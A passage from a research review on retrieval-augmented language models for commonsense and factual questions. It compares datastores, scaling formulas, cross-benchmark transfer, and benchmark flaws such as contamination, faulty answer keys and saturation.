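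The percentages also use the best setting for each test, which slightly favours the method. The gain on GPQA is the least certain. With ten retrieved passages, the overall score rose from 29.9% to 32.4%, a relative gain of only 8%, or about 11 more correct answers out of 448.

| Model | Average over all tests | MMLU Pro | MATH | GPQA, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% → 42.6% | 32.6% → 42.8% | 13.4% → 16.3% | 22.4% → 25.1% |
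| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% → 55.1% | 39.8% → 53.1% | 46.9% → 55.9% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0% → 61.6% | 49.4% → 60.6% | 56.3% → 60.3% | 29.5% → 27.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% → 71.2% | 57.8% → 65.4% | 72.3% → 77.0% | 50.8% → 45.4% |

Lyu and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across model sizes, but the largest model gained only 2.4 points on average, compared with 6.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest model's scores also fell in all three GPQA subjects, by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

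They also conclude that a store needs a variety of sources. Wikipedia alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 48.3% to 49.4% at best. The mathematics part alone reached 51.6%, close to the 52.2% for the whole store with the same compressed search. But the advantage of variety is clearer in individual tests. Different sources helped with different subjects, so an engineer who doesn't know what people will ask can't pick the right source in advance.

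Another experiment replaced CompactDS with Google Search, which gave an average of 51.3%. Lyu and colleagues removed text resembling the test questions more strictly from Google's results than from CompactDS, which could have lowered Google's score. But even before this removal, Google scored 46.4% on MMLU Pro, well below the 53.1% for CompactDS. With the stronger model QwQ 32B, the two sources did about equally well.

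Useful passages were often in the store but ranked too low. To estimate how often, Lyu and colleagues had a program pick, from 100 retrieved passages, the three that most increased the probability of the right answer. On three of the tests, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average to 71.2%, compared with 63.0% for the best realistic setting and 55.0% without retrieval. The estimate is too high because the program knew the answers, and out of 100 passages, a few will raise the probability of the right answer by chance, without giving any reason for it.

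These are all academic tests, so they show that a broad store can supply knowledge for exams, but not that it contains the facts people leave unsaid.

### Searching the training data again

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models search their own training datasets. Retrieval raised the smallest model's MMLU score from 48.7% to 60.6% and the largest model's from 76.3% to 81.9%. They estimate that achieving the same improvement through training alone would have required 4.9 times as much computation on average. Most of the gain on MMLU remained after they removed retrieved text that overlapped with the test questions.

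*NanoKnow* (2026) reports a similar result for small models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. When the models received a passage from their training data that contained the answer, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.4 for the smallest models and 1.9 for the largest. The models therefore couldn't recall many answers that had appeared in their training data.

### A formula for model size, training and store size

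Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied this more systematically. They trained models of six sizes from scratch, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model stores of different sizes from the same web collection and tested it on nine benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and ARC. Every test used the same retriever, which returned five passages.

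Their main measure is the loss L, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If the right answer a has m characters, then

L = p_θ(a | q, z)^(−1/m),

where q is the question and z the retrieved text. Taking the m-th root keeps long answers from looking worse merely because they are long. Singh and colleagues found that a single formula described the results fairly well:

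L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − C·n^(−δ)·s^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηr).

Here n is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens and r the number of stored tokens, all in billions. The symbol s stands for the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. The remaining letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Each term has a simple meaning:

- A·n^(−α) is the loss due to the model's limited size, and shrinks as the model grows.
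- B·d^(−β) is the loss due to limited training, and shrinks with more training text.
- L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training.
- C·n^(−δ)·s^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηr) is the reduction in loss from retrieval. Because of the logarithm, doubling a large store always adds about the same amount, however large it already is.

Smaller models gain more from the same store if the exponent δ is positive, and models with less training per parameter gain more if the exponent ζ is positive. On OpenBookQA, δ is 0.73, so a model with a tenth of the parameters gains 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times as much, given the same training per parameter. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks.

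The formula predicted the loss with an average error of 6.3% for combinations of model and training that it had not been fitted to. A simpler formula, in which retrieval helps every model equally, had an error of 7.0%. So the exponents improved the predictions only modestly, although they did so on all nine benchmarks. When the researchers left the 30-million-parameter size out of the fitting, the average error for that size was 33%.

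### Why a small store gave most of the gain

Stores with one token per model parameter produced a median of 91% of the largest gain observed. A model with 1 billion parameters thus got most of the benefit from a store of 1 billion tokens, and expanding the store to 20 billion tokens added little.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for MassiveDS, where accuracy kept rising up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The 91% is a share of the largest gain from stores of at most 20 billion tokens, so it doesn't show how much a far larger store would add. It also summarises the loss on nine varied benchmarks, whereas MassiveDS most clearly improved accuracy on trivia questions, which often depend on one particular document.

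A random sample of a billion web tokens is unlikely to contain any given rare fact, so much of the early gain probably comes from passages that are on the right topic but don't state the answer. Singh and colleagues found many such passages when they read what the retriever had returned for trivia questions. In other cases, a single detail was enough to correct an answer. After retrieval, one model changed its date for the election of the first Australian prime minister from 1977 to 1901.

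The experiment didn't include random passages as a comparison, so some of the reduction in loss might have come from having extra text, whatever its content. The retriever has 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest model it retrieved text for. Encoding the largest store for the 30-million-parameter model took about 12 times as much computation as training the model.

### How much of the gain comes from new text

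For the models with 728 million parameters or more, Singh and colleagues compared a store of web text that the model had not trained on with a store of its own training text. Searching the training text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from searching new text. The advantage of new text was largest for models with little training and generally shrank towards zero as training increased.

A model can improve by searching a large store even if the store contains nothing that was missing from the model's training data. Most of the measured benefit came from easier access to text the model had already processed. In these cases, retrieval fills gaps in what the model can recall, but a store built from the same kind of text may still lack the facts missing from the training data.

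However, the experiment probably underestimates the value of facts that are new to the model, because both stores came from the same web collection. A page the model has never processed can repeat what thousands of other pages state. A store of facts absent from the training data, such as deliberately written statements of the obvious, might have a larger advantage over reused text, but Singh and colleagues didn't test one.

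### Likelihood and accuracy on CommonsenseQA

On CommonsenseQA, the reduction in loss grew with the size of the model. The exponent δ was −0.43, so a model with ten times as many parameters had about 2.7 times the reduction, given the same training per parameter. The reduction was also larger for models with more training per parameter. StrategyQA was the only other benchmark with this pattern, and the effect of size was weaker there.

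These results concern likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which can rise without changing the option the model picks. Suppose a model answering the CommonsenseQA question about standing on a river gives the right answer, "bridge", a probability of 0.10 and "waterfall" 0.15. If adding a passage about rivers doubles these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.30, the model still picks "waterfall".

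Singh and colleagues therefore refitted the formula using the share of wrong answers as the loss, for the six multiple-choice benchmarks where this gave stable results. On all six, larger models and models with more training per parameter gained more accuracy from retrieval. This reverses the likelihood result on every one of these benchmarks except CommonsenseQA.

To find out where the reversal arises, they also measured each option's share of the total probability. In the river example, the shares of "bridge" and "waterfall" stay at 40% and 60%. Results based on these shares mostly matched the accuracy results. Retrieval thus made the right answer more likely for small models, but separated it from the alternatives better for larger ones. This matters especially for CommonsenseQA, because its options are so closely related that a passage on the general topic could support most of them.

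The study doesn't explain why the likelihood gain on CommonsenseQA grows with model size. Perhaps web passages seldom state the everyday fact directly, and larger models are better at inferring it. The gains were modest. In a test with the 1-billion-parameter model, retrieval helped most when the search query included the right answer, which a real system wouldn't know.

By the paper's estimate, each stored token replaced an average of 678 training tokens on CommonsenseQA, compared with 7 on OpenBookQA. Retrieval looks so efficient on CommonsenseQA mainly because extra training helps so little there. The fitted exponent β is only 0.087, so halving the term B·d^(−β) would take 2^(1/0.087) ≈ 2,900 times as much training text. Reporting bias may partly explain this, since more web text won't help much if writers keep leaving out the same everyday facts.

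### Models too small to use the text and models that don't need it

In the experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, retrieval improved accuracy more for larger models, but Llama 3.3 70B gained less from CompactDS than the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both results make sense if very small models can't use the retrieved passages and very large ones have already learned most of the information in them. The benefit would then be largest for models of intermediate size.

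Fang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall within one experiment. From the smallest model to the largest, retrieval raised MMLU scores as much as multiplying the training computation by 5.3, 7.2, 4.7, 4.2 and 2.9. The gain in percentage points shrank at every step, though, partly because the larger models had less room to improve. The model size at which retrieval helps most with everyday questions remains unknown, because MMLU tests academic knowledge and no experiment has used the same store with models ranging from millions of parameters to the current frontier.

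### When retrieved text misleads

Retrieval can also make a model lose answers it already had. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) divided questions by whether a model could answer them unaided. When a 7-billion-parameter model received passages from an ordinary search, its accuracy rose by 8.0 points on the 81.5% of questions it hadn't known and fell by 51.2 points on the other 18.5%. The net effect was

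0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points.

Even passages chosen to contain the answer lowered accuracy on the known questions by 41.6 points. Part of this loss is due to the method, because accuracy on those questions was 100% by definition and could only fall, and answers had to match the reference exactly. But good passages still produced a net gain of 4.2 points despite these problems, so the quality of the search matters.

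A model can receive individually correct passages and still answer wrongly because of distracting text beside them, as examples in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) show. Moving the relevant passages to the front didn't always help.

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models by altering the passages. One version removed the answer from an otherwise suitable passage, and another kept the answer but reworded the text. To pass, a model had to give the right answer whenever it could do so without the passage. Otherwise, it had to take the answer from the passage, or state that the information was missing if the passage didn't contain it.

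The models passed between 36% and 51% of these tests, and larger ones didn't always do better. Qwen3 scored 50% with 14 billion parameters and 47% with 32 billion, while Llama 3.1 improved from 47% with 8 billion to 51% with 70 billion. The questions came from financial, economic and policy reports, and a model can seldom answer such questions without retrieved text. For everyday questions, the more common danger is probably that a passage causes a model to miss a question it would have answered correctly without it.

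Letting the model decide when to search avoids only some of this harm. In the mathematics experiments by Shakya and colleagues, the model searched on only 7% of the GSM8K word problems. On those, search corrected 6 wrong answers and turned 16 right ones wrong. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, where the model searched most often, it scored 21.6% with retrieval and 23.9% without.

### Training a retriever to find useful background

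Some of these failures occur because retrievers look for text that resembles the question. Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReasonIR* that standard training data for retrievers consists mostly of short factual questions and documents that answer them directly. A difficult question may need background knowledge or a similar worked problem, and the text containing it may share few words with the question.

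To train a retriever for such questions, they had a language model write a hard question for each of about 100,000 informative documents. The model then wrote a second document that looked relevant but didn't help answer the question. The retriever learned to rank the first document above the second. For the question about where someone wouldn't want a fox, a suitable pair might be a text on protecting poultry from predators and one on where foxes live. The training also included long questions and over a million ordinary examples.

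On BRIGHT, a benchmark for this kind of search, the retriever scored 24.4 on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking useful documents near the top. The best earlier retriever in the comparison scored 20.9, and BM25 scored 14.8. Using a filtered version of MassiveDS, ReasonIR raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 71.1% to 75.0% and Qwen2.5 7B's GPQA score from 31.3% to 38.4%.

Having the model rewrite the question in more detail before searching raised the MMLU score slightly, to 75.6%, but lowered the GPQA score to 35.4%. Shao and colleagues suspect that the small model couldn't write good queries for GPQA's difficult questions. This limits how far a frozen model can compensate for its gaps, because it needs some knowledge of a subject to search for the rest.

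### Frontier models with search

Studies from 2026 mostly agree that search helps when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested two models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion, with and without search. Two search systems raised the score of the smaller model, Gemma 4, from 34.7 to 48.5 and 49.4, but raised GPT-5.4's score from 63.2 to only 63.9 and 64.5.

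Even a very large model can't know facts that have changed since it was trained. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy on claims about such facts by 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 42.1 points for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Even with search, 20.2% of the models' answers to questions about sport were out of date when they relied on the short snippets on the results page, compared with 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened, although the second group had only 48 answers.

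A model also has to search when it needs to. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't search on over half of one set of questions about changed facts. When Gemini did search, it answered 80.5% correctly. At a higher effort setting, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of the questions and became the most accurate model in that test. Coverage still matters with live search, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) cautions that a model's apparent search skill may partly reflect which pages the search engine has indexed.

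Everyday facts seldom change, so the results on cultural and everyday knowledge are more relevant to common sense. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a web search tool raised accuracy on French everyday trivia from 47% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 51% to 63% for the older Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that the newer model wrote better search queries.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), by contrast, web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on riddles from many cultures by 11.8 points. Of the manually classified answers that were right without search but wrong with it, 39% named the wrong thing from the right category. A Swahili riddle from Kenya asks for the home of the Lunatic Express, a nickname for the Uganda Railway. Several models answered with the railway itself, perhaps because web pages often mention the two names together.

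## Whether the gains carry over from one benchmark to another

Web search raised accuracy on French trivia but lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on riddles, so a method that helps with one set of everyday questions can do harm on another. Researchers often say that a method "generalises", but they use the word for several different results:

- The method also helps on another benchmark, with a store built from that benchmark's own training questions.
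- It helps when the store comes from a different benchmark.
- A retriever trained on one benchmark finds useful text for the questions of another.
- Other language models gain as much.
- The method helps with questions unlike those in any benchmark used to build or train it.

A public question-answering service has to answer unfamiliar questions without a training set for them. Most of the evidence comes from much easier tests, in which a separate store is built for each benchmark.

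### ZEBRA on seven more benchmarks

Molfese and colleagues tested ZEBRA, their system for retrieving solved questions, on seven benchmarks besides CommonsenseQA. They used the retriever they had trained on CommonsenseQA and retrieved five cases per question, the number that had worked best there.

In the main experiment, the cases for each benchmark came from its own training set. In another experiment, all the cases came from CommonsenseQA, so they were out of domain for the other seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over those seven and the gain over the same model without cases.

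| Model | No cases | Cases from the same benchmark | Cases from CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.2 | 69.1% | 73.6% (+4.5) | 72.3% (+3.2) |
| Llama-3 | 74.5% | 78.8% (+4.3) | 77.2% (+2.7) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 77.9% | 81.0% (+3.1) | 79.4% (+1.5) |
| Phi-3-Small | 85.0% | 86.4% (+1.4) | 85.3% (+0.3) |
| Average gain | | +3.3 | +1.9 |

When the cases came from the same benchmark as the questions, accuracy rose in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions were on QASC, where Phi-3-Small fell from 83.5% to 81.0% and Phi-3-Mini from 74.7% to 73.9%. One possible reason is that QASC questions need two facts and a case about the same concept may supply only one, but Molfese and colleagues didn't test this.

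They describe the results with CommonsenseQA cases as only 1.6 points lower on average, and conclude that the method can work in subjects that have no explained examples. That loss is small compared with total accuracy, but the average gain from adding cases fell from 3.3 points to 1.9, a drop of more than two-fifths. For Phi-3-Small, the remaining gain of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

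The gains were also uneven across benchmarks. These are averages over the four models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain with its own cases | Gain with CommonsenseQA cases |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| WinoGrande | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| PIQA | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| ARC, hard part | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| ARC, easy part | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| QASC | about 0 | 0.3 |

CommonsenseQA 2.0 accounts for 38% of the total gain with CommonsenseQA cases. Without it, the average gain would be 1.4 points, and Phi-3-Small would do slightly worse with the cases than without them. Despite their similar names, the two benchmarks have little in common, since CommonsenseQA 2.0 asks for yes/no judgments and CommonsenseQA for a choice among five options. Much of the gain on CommonsenseQA 2.0 may therefore come from having the model write down relevant facts before it judges a statement,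 which it could also do without cases.

The out-of-domain experiment changed more than the source of the questions. People wrote the explanations in the CommonsenseQA store, while Gemini wrote those in the other stores. The retriever had also been trained on the questions in the CommonsenseQA store, so only the questions being answered were new to it. Adding Gemini's explanations to that store would separate the effect of who wrote the explanations from the effect of their subject. Using cases from PIQA or WinoGrande to answer questions from another benchmark would test the retriever on a store it hadn't been trained on.

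The published paper gives two figures for Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on WinoGrande with cases from the same benchmark, 72.9% in one table and 79.2% in another, probably because someone transposed two digits. The averages above use 72.9%, a gain of 5.6 points. The other figure would mean a gain of 11.9 points, far more than any other model achieved on that benchmark. The paper's estimate of a 1.6-point loss relies on 79.2%, and with 72.9% the loss is about 1.4 points.

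The other problem is in the table that compares ZEBRA with earlier generators such as Rainier. It lists Llama-3 with ZEBRA at 63.2% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 69.4% on WinoGrande, but two other tables have these scores swapped. The average is the same either way, but in this table ZEBRA appears to have lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2.0, when it probably raised it by 5.1 points.

### Retrievers trained on other questions

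RACo's retriever searches written statements and learns from questions paired with suitable statements. Yu and colleagues trained one retriever each on pairs from OpenBookQA, CommonGen and CommonsenseQA, and a fourth on pairs from all their datasets. They then used each retriever for every benchmark.

| Retriever trained on | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
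| OpenBookQA | 71.1% | 69.6% | 57.6% | 81.5% |
| CommonGen | 73.4% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 83.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 71.6% | 59.8% | 82.9% |
| All datasets | 75.1% | 70.4% | 60.2% | 84.0% |

Without retrieval, accuracy was 53.8% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 77.3% on CREAK. The retriever trained on CommonsenseQA raised these scores by 6.0 and 5.5 points, close to the 6.4 and 6.7 points from the retriever trained on all the datasets. The CommonsenseQA retriever also did better on OpenBookQA than the retriever trained on OpenBookQA.

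Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. On CommonsenseQA, the retriever trained on OpenBookQA scored nearly four points lower than the one trained on CommonsenseQA. OpenBookQA supplied only 5,000 training pairs, in which the statements to retrieve were science facts. The number and variety of training examples may therefore matter more than whether they come from the benchmark being tested. Yu and colleagues recommend training on several datasets, which gave the best average score.

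They trust the results on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and CREAK more, because the questions in those benchmarks don't come from a commonsense knowledge source. RACo's store has an advantage on CommonsenseQA, whose questions were built from ConceptNet, because it includes the Open Mind sentences from which ConceptNet grew.

The experiment tests only whether the retriever transfers. Yu and colleagues still trained the reader on each benchmark's own questions, so the results don't show how RACo would do on a benchmark without a training set.

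### Training on questions made from a knowledge graph

Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, tested language models on benchmarks without training them on those benchmarks' questions. Their method changes the model's parameters and uses no retrieval, but it shows how much a result can depend on where a benchmark came from.

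A program first turns triples into practice questions. For example, it can turn a triple about the purpose of losing weight into "losing weight is for", with "being healthier" as the right answer. The wrong answers, here "embedded software" and "buying things in store", are tails of other triples with the same relation. The model gives each option i a score Sᵢ, based on how probable it finds the words of the completed sentence. If y is the right answer and m the number of options, training reduces the loss

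L = (1/m) Σ_{i ≠ y} max(0, η − S_y + Sᵢ).

The loss is zero once the right answer's score exceeds every other score by at least the margin η.

Ma and colleagues made one set of questions from ATOMIC and another mainly from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata. They trained RoBERTa-large on each set and on both together, then tested each resulting model on five benchmarks. The two not yet mentioned in this report are SocialIQA, which derives from ATOMIC and consists of questions about social situations, and aNLI, which tests whether a model can choose the more plausible explanation of how a story got from its beginning to its end.

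| Training questions | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA | aNLI | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 45.0% | 65.5% | 67.6% | 57.5% |
| From ATOMIC | 63.1% | 64.2% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 59.6% |
| From ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata | 54.8% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 59.4% |
| From both sets | 63.2% | 67.4% | 70.5% | 72.4% | 60.9% |
| The benchmark's own | 76.6% | 78.5% | 85.6% | 79.2% | 79.3% |

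With both sets of questions, accuracy rose by 15.9 points on SocialIQA and 22.4 on CommonsenseQA, the two benchmarks derived from these knowledge bases. It rose by only 3.4 to 5.0 points on the other three benchmarks. A study that used only SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA would have greatly overestimated how much the method helps elsewhere.

Shared facts don't explain all of the difference. Training on ATOMIC alone raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 19.2 points, although that benchmark comes from ConceptNet. When the model instead trained on the same ATOMIC questions and right answers by filling in hidden words rather than choosing between options, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell slightly, to 43.8%. Most of the 19.2 points therefore seem to come from practice at choosing answers rather than from the facts in ATOMIC. On SocialIQA, however, filling in hidden words with ATOMIC raised accuracy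 by 6.6 points, so ATOMIC's facts probably contributed there.

Gaps in the graphs made it harder to write good practice questions, because some answers marked wrong were right, as also happened with CAR. One question began "A person can", and all three of its options were defensible. People answered only 78% of a sample of the ATOMIC questions correctly, and 81% of the other questions. When Ma and colleagues kept only the ATOMIC questions that a model found difficult, accuracy on CommonsenseQA dropped from 64.2% to 46.4%, partly because the filter tended to keep these unfair questions.

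A follow-up paper, *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge* (Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022), drew practice questions from a wider range of relations. RoBERTa-large reached the same average accuracy as before, 66.8%, with only 5% of the available questions. If the gain depended mainly on learning particular facts, leaving out 95% of the questions should have lowered it considerably.

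In the 2022 study, the practice questions raised RoBERTa-large's scores by about 19 points on the two benchmarks derived from the knowledge bases and by 4.5 on the other three. The study concludes that most of the improvement came on the other three, but there it is comparing its best model, a version of T5 with about 3 billion parameters, with the smaller RoBERTa-large. T5's advantage could come from its size, so it is weak evidence that the added knowledge transfers well.

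### Test questions that resemble the store

ZEBRA's cases and part of RACo's store come from the benchmarks' own training sets, so some of them closely resemble the test questions. In CommonsenseQA, a case and a test question may come from the same set of triples, as the two questions about revolving doors probably did.

ZEBRA kept a little over half its gain with out-of-domain cases, and RACo kept about three-quarters or more of its gain without its benchmark data. These experiments give a rough idea of how much similar questions matter, but they could overestimate the effect because they also removed useful knowledge from the store.

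A better control would keep the store but remove every question written from the same triples as a test question, along with any close paraphrase. A second version of the store could leave out the same number of unrelated questions, to keep the two the same size. The difference in accuracy between the two would show how much the system relied on near-matches. In Fang and colleagues' study, most of the gain on MMLU remained after a similar check.

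### Test questions in the model's training data

The model may also have trained on the questions used to test it, since anyone can download them with their answers. Molfese and colleagues used the development sets of CommonsenseQA, CommonsenseQA 2.0, PIQA, WinoGrande and QASC because the answers to the test sets aren't public.

Memorised answers could lower or raise the measured gain from retrieval. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without retrieved cases, which leaves less for retrieval to improve. But a similar case might prompt the model to recall an answer it would otherwise have missed, and this would look like better reasoning.

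One control is to use a model whose training data is public, search that data for the test questions, and compare the gain on questions that appear in it with the gain on those that don't. Another is to write new questions after the model's training has ended. Keeping the answers secret may be less effective than it seems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks in how well they distinguish the leading models, although only four of its 60 benchmarks were private.

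### Faulty questions and giveaways

Some benchmark questions have a doubtful answer key. *VarBench* (2024) lists 29 such questions in CommonsenseQA. One is about a thin film that seemed fragile. Its right answer is "indestructible", but its wrong options include "unbreakable", "durable" and "indestructible" again. Another is about who a police officer is likely to work for, and its wrong options include "direct traffic". If the 29 come from the development set, which has about 1,200 questions, they make up roughly 2% of it, though the list may be incomplete.

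Errors of this kind affect a model's score both with and without retrieval, so they needn't create a false gain. But cases retrieved from the same benchmark could show a model which of several defensible answers the benchmark's writers tended to prefer. Gemini wrote ZEBRA's explanations to fit the answer keys, so where a key in a training set is wrong, the store contains an argument for the wrong answer. Researchers could address both problems by having new annotators check the keys and then recalculating the gain on only the sound questions.

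Multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined HellaSwag, a widely used test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. An older language model wrote the wrong continuations. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked all 10,042 questions in the validation set and found that 68.6% had grammar or spelling errors in the wrong options, while only 24.1% had them in the right option. It also found implausible phrases in the wrong options of 85.1% of the questions, such as a list of car seat materials that named only "vinyl", four times.

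Chizhov and colleagues then removed the text that the options were supposed to continue. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Many of these unchanged choices were wrong, so memorised answers are unlikely to be the main explanation. For 18% of the questions, all ten models tested this way still chose correctly.

They made the same check on two of the benchmarks used for ZEBRA, with the model Gemma 3 12B. Guessing scores 50% on both.

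| Benchmark | Full question | Question removed | Replaced with filler text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

When the model saw only the answer options, its accuracy on WinoGrande fell to chance. On PIQA, it kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, even without knowing the goal. PIQA can still be useful, because recognising that an action makes no physical sense can require common sense whatever the goal. But the model may also have used differences in wording.

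Cases from PIQA's training set could make such differences easier to spot. This might help explain why ZEBRA's gain on PIQA fell from 3.8 points to 1.4 when the cases came from CommonsenseQA instead, though the change of subject could have had the same effect. To check, researchers could give the model the retrieved cases and the options but hide the test question. If accuracy still rose, the cases would be helping it exploit clues in the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that checks for such shortcuts, writing errors, and signs that a test has leaked into training data.

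### Stronger models

Molfese and colleagues tested ZEBRA on only four small models, all from 2024 or earlier. They describe the gain on CommonsenseQA as about the same for all four, but it ranged from 1.4 to 5.1 points. On the other seven benchmarks, models that did better without cases gained less from them.

Models with high scores have less room to improve, which only partly explains the pattern. Mistral-v0.2 got 30.9% of the questions wrong without help, and cases from CommonsenseQA reduced its errors by about a tenth. Phi-3-Small got 15.0% wrong, and the same cases reduced its errors by only about a fiftieth. The two models are similar in size, so the difference probably reflects what they had already learned.

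Four small models are too few to predict the effect on a current model, and the scaling study by Singh and colleagues stopped at 3 billion parameters. A direct test would run such a model without help, with the writing step alone, with random cases, and with retrieved cases.

### How much the established tests can still measure

Running that experiment on the established benchmarks might reveal little, because the strongest models may already answer nearly every question correctly. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to be reliable. Their index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅ on a test of n questions:

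SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²).

SE is an estimate of how much the difference between the two scores could vary by chance. An index near 1 means the observed difference is small compared with this variation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7.

That number depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 1,225 questions. The index uses √n, which is 35 here, and comes to about 0.88, which counts as high. Dividing by n, as the usual formula for the margin of error does, would give about 0.01, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues found that using n left the order of the benchmarks much the same but kept only 18.3% of them in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation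 than for counting how many are saturated.

Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those released more than five years earlier and 42.9% of those from the previous two years. The trend with age alone wasn't statistically significant, but age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the factors were considered together. CommonsenseQA, PIQA and WinoGrande all date from 2018 or 2019.

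Scores for the newest models on these three tests are hard to find. Developers now leave some older tests out of their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no results for MMLU or MATH-500. A missing score doesn't prove that a model has mastered a test, because developers may have other reasons for omitting it.

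Faulty questions further limit how much improvement a benchmark can measure when scores are already high. If a model scores 95% and 2% of the answer keys are wrong, better knowledge could add only about three points. ZEBRA's gains on small models were about that size.

### CommonWhy and the case for harder questions

The "why" questions in *CommonWhy* leave more room for improvement. One of them is why the politician Katarina Barley wouldn't need a visa to travel to the UK. A model can answer that she is a German citizen, has UK citizenship, or holds diplomatic status.

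To build the benchmark, Toroghi and colleagues collected general rules from earlier datasets and had GPT-5.1 write similar ones. Two people checked each rule, and a program filled in names from Wikidata. Annotators then looked for other valid explanations. GPT-4o judged a model's answer correct if it matched any explanation on the resulting list.

The table divides the questions into two equal groups by how many Wikidata triples cover the people and things they mention. KGR and KB-Binder are methods that give GPT-5.1 access to Wikidata.

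| System | Less-documented subjects | Better-documented subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with KGR | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with KB-Binder | 18.5% | 20.5% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The scores may also be too low, because Toroghi and colleagues kept an additional explanation only if both annotators had found it. This makes the list reliable but leaves out valid answers that only one annotator thought of, and a model that gave such an answer would be marked wrong.

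Access to the Wikidata knowledge graph barely helped. With KGR, GPT-5.1 writes an answer, and a program then uses the graph to correct its claims. KGR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on less-documented subjects and raised it by 1.8 on the others, an average gain of about half a point. KB-Binder did far worse because it relies on database queries, which can't supply the unstated rule that connects the facts to the answer.

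Missing facts in the graph can't explain these results, because Toroghi and colleagues made sure Wikidata contained the facts each question required. The models did only 0.6 to 4.2 points worse on less-documented subjects, although they had probably learned less about them. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in connecting the facts. Solved examples might help with that, but Toroghi and colleagues tested neither retrieved examples nor retrieved text.

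*CommonWhy* would suit such a test because each question comes with the relevant triples and the general rule that links them to an answer. Researchers could give a model only the triples, only the rule, or both, to find out which kind of knowledge it lacks. They could then check whether a retriever can find the same information in a store built without the benchmark.
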